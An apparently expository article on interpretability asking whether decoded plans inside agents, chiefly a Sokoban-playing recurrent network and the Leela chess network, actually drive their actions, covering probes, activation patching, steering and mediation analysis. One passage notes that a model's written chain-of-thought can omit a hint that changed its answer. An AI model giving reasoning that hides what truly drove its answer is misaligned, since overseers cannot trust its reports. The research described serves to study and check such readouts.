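# Does decoding an agent's imagined future reveal what drives its choices?

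## What it would mean for a decoded plan to drive an action

An AI agent is a program that takes in an observation, such as a camera image or a position on a game board, produces an action, and repeats. Most current agents use a neural network, and the part that turns observations into actions is called the *policy*. Some policies react to the observation more or less directly. Others first compute something about the future, such as where a pushed box will come to rest or what the camera will show in two seconds. Researchers can turn this hidden computation into pictures, maps of arrows and sentences. The results often look like a direct view of the agent's plan, and they may be one, but they don't show by themselves whether the network acts on its forecast. A network can hold an accurate forecast of its own next moves in one place and compute those moves somewhere else, without using the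 forecast.

### Agents, world models and readouts

A network summarizes its situation in a *latent state*, a vector of numbers computed between observation and action. Some designs add a *world model*, a learned network that predicts what follows from a state and an action. In the survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it as a probability distribution, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the latent state at time t and aₜ is the action. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action gives a sequence of future states, called a *rollout*. An agent can run several rollouts, add up the rewards the model predicts along each, and take the first action of the rollout with the highest total.

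People can't interpret a latent state just by looking at it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's influential 2018 agent, for example, turns an image of 64 by 64 pixels into a list of 32 numbers. To learn what such numbers stand for, people need a *readout*, a human-readable rendering of them. The readouts in use fall into three families.

A *decoder* is a network trained to turn a latent state back into an image or other observation. Decoding every state in a rollout produces a video of the predicted future. Zidan and colleagues give decoders two roles. The mismatch between decoded and real images provides a training signal, and the decoded images let people see what the model predicts. Neither role involves choosing an action, and some world models have no decoder at all. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, in which the part that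 picks the action receives only the compressed image code and the state of a memory component. Deleting that agent's decoder after training would therefore not change its actions.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce on a given input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant, and picks the label with the highest score, such as "this box will move left". The *logit lens*, a related tool for language models, needs no training. It passes a middle layer's activations through the output layer to show what the model would output if it stopped there.

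The remaining family is verbal reports, which are of two kinds. *Chain-of-thought* is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer or action. Because the model computes each new word from the words before it, this text can be a step in producing the answer. A text description of activations usually plays no part in producing the answer, because a second model, or a separate run of the same one, generates it from an activation vector while the original run continues unaffected.

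### Plausible and faithful

The standard vocabulary for judging readouts comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if an engineer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a classifier, the generator's sentences will resemble good human explanations whatever the classifier did.

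Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether they are faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users more successful does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, even though those words played no special part in producing it. Decoded video can mislead viewers in the same way, because a decoder trained on real camera frames tends to produce frames that look real, and their realism is evidence about the decoder's training.

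Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will fail to match that process on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a region of inputs. This seems the right standard for agents, because a decoded plan might account for nearly every move in easy positions but few in hard ones.

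### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe's high accuracy in predicting an agent's next five moves doesn't show that the agent has a plan and is following it, because the accuracy may have simpler explanations.

One possibility is that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. They also built a *control task* by randomly giving each word one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. A probe with one hidden layer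 scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the linear probe's score depends far less on memorising.

Researchers still use the method, with controls designed for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a particular hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for states early in the chain than for late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so in this case the probes were picking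 up more than position. On the scale used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another mundane explanation is that the observation already contained the information. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. Probes even perform fairly well on networks with random weights. A competent player's next moves are often predictable from the board position, and the probe may be learning to make that prediction itself.

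Even when a network computes the information, it may not use it. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the network on its own task, freeze it, and then train the probe on its activations. The second step doesn't involve the network's output, so it can't show whether that output depends on what the probe found. Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model improved on examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not reliably predict a large loss in performance when it was removed. Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can recover a property that was useless for the network's training task.

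*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, accordingly recommends probes as a source of hypotheses, which then need to be tested with other methods.

### Changing the plan and watching the action

An *intervention* changes one internal quantity to see what effect it has. Everything downstream of the change is recomputed, so that any effect can reach the output, and the rest is held fixed. *Ablation* removes or zeroes part of the network's computation. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another and measures the effect on the output. *Steering* pushes behaviour a chosen way by adding a vector to the activations, which changes the original activation vector h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation during one behaviour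 minus the average during its opposite.

An experimenter can use these tools to ask how much of an effect passes through the plan. Suppose a probe reads the plans of two hypothetical networks, A and B, equally well. In both, changing the observation, for example by adding a wall on the left, lowers the probability of the action "left" from 0.9 to 0.1. The experimenter then runs each network on the new observation but patches in the plan from the old one.

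| Condition | Chance of "left" in A | Chance of "left" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Old observation, old plan | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New observation, new plan | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New observation, old plan held fixed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With its plan held fixed, network A moves only from 0.9 to 0.7. The new observation therefore causes 0.2 of the total 0.8 change by other routes, and the remaining 0.6, or 75% of the total, goes through the plan. Network B moves all the way to 0.1 even with its old plan held fixed, so none of the change in this choice goes through its plan, although that plan is accurate and legible.

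The reasoning comes from the statistics of cause and effect, where an intermediate variable such as the plan is called a *mediator*. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect as the change that remains when the mediator keeps the value it would have had anyway, which is 0.2 in network A. The remaining 0.6 is the *total indirect effect*, a term that *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces to Robins and Greenland. The experimenter can also measure the indirect part by keeping the old observation, patching in the new plan, and seeing how far the action moves. The two measurements agree in a linear system but can differ in a neural network.

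Pearl gives an example of this gap. A patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The patient does not recover with the drug alone or, assuming that aspirin does nothing by itself, with aspirin alone. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect therefore attributes the whole benefit to the path through aspirin, whereas supplying aspirin without the drug attributes none of it to that path. A plan could likewise influence the action only when the observation fits it. An experimenter who swapped in a new plan, left the observation alone and saw no change would then be wrong to conclude that the plan has no influence.

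An experimenter can run the same case twice on a network, which is a great advantage over studying patients. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. Vig and colleagues treated parts of the network as mediators and measured how much of such shifts passed through each. In a related test on the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of its 144 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total, which surprised the researchers because these models are so nonlinear. The two ways of dividing an effect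 may therefore agree in practice, but this needs to be checked.

A result like network B's needs careful interpretation, because the experimenter holds fixed only the patched activations. If the network keeps a second copy of its plan elsewhere, that copy updates with the new observation, and its influence shows up as a direct effect. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about removing information, since behaviour may stay the same because the network has other copies or other pathways. Pairing a new observation with an old plan is also artificial. The combination may be *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it never appeared in training, and an odd action might then reflect the mismatch more than the plan.

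### Causes of an action and causes of a policy

All of these experiments examine one action at a time in a trained network. An imagined future can also influence an agent's choices earlier, during training. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside its own learned simulation. The imagined rollouts shaped its policy, but the trained agent computes each action from the current image code and memory state without running a rollout, so an experimenter would have no rollout to patch.

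PlaNet, a later system, instead runs its world model forward while it is deciding, according to Zidan and colleagues, so interfering with a rollout can change the move that follows. A decoder that doesn't influence any action may still have shaped the latent state during training, because the network learned to keep whatever the decoder needed to rebuild the image. An agent's imagination can therefore shape how its policy is learned without affecting what the policy does afterwards, so claims about training and claims about action need separate evidence.

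### Four questions for a decoded plan

The distinctions above amount to four questions about any agent with a decoded plan. Few experiments answer all four for the same system.

1. Can the readout recover the plan better from the agent's internals than from the observation alone? In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the board itself gives away many of the coming moves. The natural check is to train the same probe on the raw observation, and perhaps on an untrained copy of the network. If those probes do as well, the result shows that the task is predictable and says little about the agent.

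2. Does the content come from the agent or from the readout method? A flexible probe can memorise, and a decoder can fill in details from its training images. Text describers have a shortcut of their own: they may reconstruct the input that the original model received and work out a likely explanation from that. Barez and colleagues report that such failures are severe and common in existing describers. Comparison with a suitable control can expose this kind of problem. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, examined language models that reason in vectors, and found that patterns which earlier researchers had taken for signs of search also appeared in models without the mechanism supposed to produce them.

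3. Does changing the plan change the action as the readout predicts? A change of some sort is weak evidence, since enough damage to almost any part of a network will alter what it does. If the experimenter rewrites a plan to go left into a plan to go right, the agent should go right. Changes of the same size to randomly chosen parts of the network should not have that effect.

4. Does the plan settle the action, or does something bypass or override it? A *bypass* is a route from observation to action that does not go through the decoded plan, as in network B. Chain-of-thought can have one too, for instance when a hint in the question changes a model's answer and the written reasoning never mentions the hint. In an *override*, the plan does have influence but other parts of the network decide the action. Steering towards "left" might raise the chance of going left from 0.1 to 0.3, exactly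 in the direction that the readout predicts, and the agent would still usually go right.

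## A Sokoban-playing network whose plan can be read and rewritten

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player can push boxes one at a time but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before that becomes obvious, so researchers use the game to study planning. The levels discussed here mostly have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

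In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a family of networks that play Sokoban well. The networks are *model-free*, meaning that their designers gave them no world model or search procedure, and training only reinforced choices that led to reward. They nevertheless outperform MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned world model, and they solve more levels when forced to stand still for a few moves before starting. This looks like planning, though a large stock of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside one of these networks and then tried to rewrite it.

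### A map of future moves

The network is called DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, laid out like the board, and each calculation mainly combines a square's numbers with those of its eight neighbours. After the third tick, an output stage turns the last layer's contents into a move. Bush and colleagues trained their copy on 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

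They guessed that a planner built this way would store its plan square by square, so they looked for two facts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right, or "never", which means it doesn't happen in the rest of the level. The correct labels depend on what this agent goes on to do, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

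The basic probe is linear, reads the 32 numbers at one square, and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values. A wider version also reads the eight neighbouring squares. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board, where seven numbers record whether a square holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. Because the agent never revisits most squares, a probe could reach high accuracy by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which drops when a probe misses cases or gives false positives, averaged over the five values.

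On the network's second layer, the one-square probe for box pushes scored about 0.93 out of 1. On the raw board it scored about 0.25 and missed every upward, downward and leftward push. That baseline is weak, since one square of the board doesn't show where the nearest target is. The nine-square probe gives a fairer comparison, scoring about 0.52 on the raw board and 0.95 on the network. The network has evidently gathered the relevant information from across the board and stored the result at the square concerned, since a probe with only 160 weights could compute little of it.

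Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, up to ten ahead. Probes for this read an entire layer and had 10,240 weights, yet they beat the raw-board baseline only slightly. The plan seems to be a map of arrows, and a person reading it can't always tell which arrow the agent will follow first. Drawn on the board, the arrows usually form routes that lead boxes to targets. Some arrows are wrong, more often for the agent's walking than for box pushes, but most of these mistakes disappear as play continues.

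### Writing a different plan into the network

To test whether the network uses this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. In the first type, all the boxes lie in one region of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the second, three boxes already sit next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting them, for 200 levels per type. The agent takes the short route without intervention, so they tried to make it take the long one by editing the map.

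The researchers steered the network with vectors taken from the probe. The probe has learned a vector of 32 weights for each value. Adding that vector to the 32 numbers at a square raises the probe's score for that value.

1. Before every move, add the "never" vector to each square along the short route.
2. Add a direction vector to the first square of the long path or, in the box levels, to the square where the box starts.
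3. Stop adding the direction vector once the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.
4. Let the agent play on, and count a success only if it solves the level by the long way.

As a control, the researchers repeated everything with vectors from probes that had random weights, scaled to about the same length. They used five trained probes and five random ones. The table gives the average success rates, with standard deviations in brackets.

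| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained vectors clearly outperform the random ones, but the random ones do better than one might expect. With an average of 27.8% and a spread of 37.9, at least one of the five random vectors must have worked in well over half of the levels. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, so almost any disturbance that spoils the short one will send the agent down the long one. The box levels are a harder test at the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked and trained ones worked four times in five. At the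 first layer, the gap in the box levels is much smaller, with trained vectors working 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%.

The changes to the rest of the map are more telling. The researchers wrote in one arrow and some "nevers". In the examples they show, the plan decoded four moves later contained the long route, including arrows that nobody had added. We would expect the network to fill in the rest of the route if the edited squares feed into the process that builds the plan. If the edit had only made the output stage choose a different first move, there would be no reason for the distant squares to change.

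Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plan could improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. Without extra time, the agent makes this mistake in all 200 levels. Adding one arrow that leads the agent into the corridor, or one that pushes the near box out of the way, enabled it to solve levels it otherwise loses. This improvement is unlikely to be due to damage, because random damage rarely makes a player better.

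In these trap levels, the effect of an edit depended heavily on the layer. At layer 2, the agent arrow worked very well, while the box arrow did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box arrow was much more effective than the agent arrow. Other networks also showed a mismatch between where probes could best read the plan and where edits most changed behaviour. In a version with nine layers and one tick per move, the box plan was readable at layers 6 to 8. Editing it at layer 6 changed the agent's behaviour far more than editing it at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. A network with no memory (a ResNet) responded very well to edits at its first layer, where probes were less accurate than at later layers. Someone who edited only the layer with the best probe score would have underestimated how much these plans affect behaviour.

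### What the network does with extra time

If the map is a plan the agent is still forming, it should improve while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for its first five moves in 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the map at each tick. The maps in all three layers matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

Waiting helped the agent solve levels with long corridor traps. It was tested on 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. It solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed to wait three moves to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. In decoded plans from the longest corridors, a line of arrows grew backward from the far end, one stretch at a time. Once the line reached the entrance, the arrow for pushing the near box into the corridor mouth was replaced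 by one for pushing it aside, and the agent then solved the level.

The same pattern appeared during training. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The network started to benefit from extra time at about the same stage that the probes started to work well. This is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together early in training.

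Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion moves and noticed that it often delays on its own. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every move carries a small penalty. The decoded plan tends to be poor when a loop begins, with an F1 score of 51%, versus 68% at comparable moments outside loops. It then improves faster than usual, by 0.96 points per move versus 0.60. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six moves at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared.

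In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the agent stand still whenever it was about to start a loop, for as many moves as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 moves or more, so whatever the loops achieve mostly doesn't depend on the walking. The simplest explanation is that the agent delays while its plan is unfinished. However, a probe trained to detect whether the agent is in a loop performed badly, so nobody has found the signal that would trigger the delay.

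### A harder test of the same probes

Taufeeque and colleagues reasonably objected that most of the levels in the experiments with long and short routes are toys that need little foresight, so an edit that works there may fail in a real puzzle. They tested probes for the same two facts on the hard set of a standard collection of Sokoban levels, using 24,000 data points. They checked whether rewriting a direction at one square made the agent or the box go that way, which is a more specific test than whether the route changed.

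They also had to refine the edit, because adding a fixed vector can be too strong for one square and too weak for another. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level, and sets its scores for the other directions to zero. They report seeing no causal effects on the hard levels without this refinement.

Even so, most of their probes had little effect. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4% and changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The probe for agent directions had an F1 score of 72.3% but changed the move in only 7.1% of cases. The probes for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next each succeeded in about 5% of cases. The box-to-push-next probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe but had slightly less influence, so accuracy was a poor predictor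 of influence here.

Later work quotes higher figures from this paper, 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions. These are best-case scores, which count a position as a success if at least one of the alternative directions works. The researchers used this measure after noticing that the network tends not to follow edits that would get a box stuck. For example, it might not push a box against a wall if the box would later have to come off the wall to reach its target. The best-case score is a fair measure of whether the box plan affects the action at all. The average score is closer to what a person would get by choosing one new direction and keeping to it.

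This resistance resembles an override, because the edited arrow has influence but other information in the network outweighs it. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that contradictory activations may simply have disrupted the network, since they edited only the square of the box or agent concerned and the activations at other squares still described the old plan. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and switched to it. In one nearly empty level, it followed a roundabout route for the four moves in which they imposed it, then took a shorter one on the fifth.

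Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from some small custom levels that the network gives priority to the box plan and treats agent directions as secondary guidance. That makes sense in Sokoban, where the difficult part is deciding where the boxes go, and the box that needs pushing determines where the worker should be. This priority may explain most of the gap between the two groups' results. In the levels where Bush and colleagues redirected the agent with up to 98.8% success, the agent was walking towards the boxes and had nothing to push, so agent directions were its only guidance.

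### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe may give weight to numbers that merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to analyze the same network without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and each of these, taken across the board, forms a *channel* that can be viewed as a picture of the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, few enough to inspect by hand.

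Many of the network's channels can be read directly. For example, one is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down, and another on squares from which it will push a box right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these *path channels* and count 59 of them: 20 for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the more distant future. The network can therefore store two different pushes for the same square, and the later one moves into a short-term channel after the earlier one has happened. The remaining 37 channels include some that hold only the next move, some that mark targets and boxes, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

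To test this sorting, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. This is gentler than setting the channels to zero throughout, because the network can still use them for short calculations, though not to remember a plan. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 random path channels, which still cut it by 41.3%. The stored plan evidently matters for solving levels, but the test can't show that the network follows the plan's content, since losing any important memory would hurt performance.

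Over 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited path channels directly, according to their labels, and tested whether they could make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. Editing box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Editing agent channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. So the agent probe's low success rate was partly due to the probe itself. The researchers found that it had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. They attribute the remaining gap between agent and box channels to the test including moves that push a box, which agent channels don't affect.

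The network's wiring supports this. In one example, an agent channel for "down" copies the box channel for "down", shifted one square to where the worker must stand to push. Editing only the agent's arrow would then make it compete with a box plan that still points in the original direction.

Editing the channels for the next move succeeded 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. Those channels sit just before the output stage, so these results confirm that they control the next move but provide little evidence about planning.

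### How the plan gets built

Because the path channels have plain meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out part of the planning method from the network's weights. That part works roughly as follows.

1. The input layers switch on short pieces of path next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square per calculation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the straight way is blocked.
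3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a piece of path and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" box channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active and the network didn't settle on one. When they turned the negative values near a wall into positive ones, the plan ran straight through the wall. They found the same main components in four more separately trained copies of the network.

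If paths grow at a fixed pace and the first to connect suppresses its rivals, the network should have no preference for short paths as such. Short paths should usually win only because they connect sooner. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The agent took the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short route. Someone watching only ordinary play would have wrongly concluded that the agent likes short paths. The researchers had to understand the mechanism to find a case where the two explanations predict different choices.

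Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that runs from both ends at once and includes evaluation, because the decoded arrows often start along a tempting but impossible route and then move to one that works. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best, and concludes with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. Its researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. The 2025 paper takes an intermediate position. It describes pieces of path that compete, with the strength of each piece acting somewhat like a value but not measuring the path's length or cost.

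This disagreement matters less than it seems for explaining what drives the agent's actions, because a route that wins by growing faster can determine the moves just as firmly as one that wins on its merits. It matters more for interpreting the map, because a route's presence there shows that it won the competition, but not that the network compared it with the alternatives and found it best.

### How far this goes

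The evidence that this network acts on its plan is about as good as any in current interpretability research, but the setting is unusually favorable. DRC(3,3) has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its layers have the same layout as the board, so experimenters can look for the plan about a given square at or near that square's position in the layers. Neither a robot's camera image nor a language model's text has such a grid of future positions. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

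Their ResNet result is a partial answer, since that network has no special memory or repeated ticks. But it still processes a grid with local calculations, and its plans work a little differently. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their own ResNet rebuilds its plan from scratch at every move, so standing still doesn't improve the plan.

Another limitation is that Bush and colleagues decided in advance to look for arrows on squares, and a probe trained on arrows can't find anything else. Their failed search for a list of future moves shows that the method can rule out a guess, but researchers have to come up with the guess first. The inspection of all 96 channels goes further, but it still leaves 21 without a label. The success rates also don't show how much an ordinary move depends on the plan. Bush and colleagues' version of the network has a bypass around the recurrent layers that passes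 its encoding of the board directly to the output stage. To measure how much the bypass contributes, an experimenter would have to change the board while holding the old plan fixed, as with networks A and B earlier.

The known mechanism doesn't explain everything the agent does, either. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. In other levels, moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, changes which plan the agent follows, for no reason they could find.

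## A chess network that finds the winning line and plays something else

When researchers edited the Sokoban network's plan on hard levels, the network often made the same move it would have made without the edit. A similar mismatch between plan and move occurs without editing in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program built around a neural network. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranks the winning move highest partway through its calculation, but its last layers then replace that move with a worse one.

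Leela normally searches through sequences of moves and replies, using a network to help choose which moves to try and to estimate who is winning. Most of the experiments below turn off the search and use only the policy network, which gives every legal move in a position a probability in a single pass. Without search, Leela still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which few human players do.

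The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Leela keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps a vector for each word, and attention heads carry information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Researchers looking for a future move inside the network can therefore examine the vectors for the squares it involves, as they could in the Sokoban network.

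### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that chose the knight move by looking ahead should hold important information at h4, even though the knight never goes there.

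The first test used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, chosen to greatly affect Leela's choice but hardly affect the weaker network's. They then copied the activations at one square, in one layer, from the changed position into the original one. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

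The second test removed a single connection in L12H12, an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight for this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Consistent with this, the third move's square matters most just before layer 12, and the first move's square matters most after it.

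Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple probe to find the third move's landing square from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Both networks receive the same board, so the probe can't be working out most of the answers from the board by itself.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probe accuracy falls with distance and is low for the seventh move, though still better than on an untrained network. L12H12 also matters for these later moves, but its importance depends on the type of puzzle. Among three-move puzzles, it matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move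 goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line and found that disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Of the experiments in these studies, this comes closest to swapping one plan for another, and the network's move changes as we would expect if the plan drove its choice.

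### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails because they saw no reason to expect the best line to be inside the network in those cases. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the best line is often there. They mainly used the logit lens, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped at a middle layer.

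The standard lens doesn't work on Leela. In most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, and a researcher can send that total straight to the output stage. Leela rescales the total after every addition, so a vector from layer 5 isn't in the form that the output stage requires. The researchers therefore ran the later layers with everything they would add set to zero, leaving only the rescaling, and removed the constants that the rescaling steps add. They then passed the vectors for all 64 squares through the usual output stage to get a full set of move probabilities for each layer.

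To check that these readings were meaningful, the researchers had the layers play chess against each other. The reading taken before layer 0, the first layer, earned a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at layer 14, which gives the full network's output. The readings do produce meaningful chess, and much of the network's strength appears only in its last few layers.

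Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzle* for a position in which the correct move is the favourite at some middle layer but not in the output. They searched the Lichess puzzles for positions that met four conditions:

1. The best line has at least three moves.
2. A weaker network gives the first move less than 5% but the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the idea is hard to spot and the reply is close to forced.
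3. The correct first move is Leela's favourite at a middle layer and loses that place by the end.
4. After the first move has been played, Leela gives each of the player's remaining moves more than 50%.

This left 8,648 positions. The same basic filters, applied to puzzles that Leela solves, gave 23,601, so forgotten puzzles are not rare. The fourth condition shows only that Leela can finish the win once somebody has started it, not that it foresaw the win from the starting position.

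### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook on g3 stands between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. White wins as follows.

1. The rook captures on g7 and gives check.
2. Black takes the rook.
3. The rook no longer blocks the diagonal, so White's queen takes Black's queen on h4.

The table gives the probabilities of the winning move and two others at several layers.

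| Reading | Rook takes g7 (wins) | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 2.9% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Layer 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| Layer 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Output | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

The network plays the king move, which it had given almost no weight until layer 12. The move is a serious mistake. Stockfish, another chess engine, puts White about six pawns ahead after the rook capture and about two and a half pawns behind after the king move.

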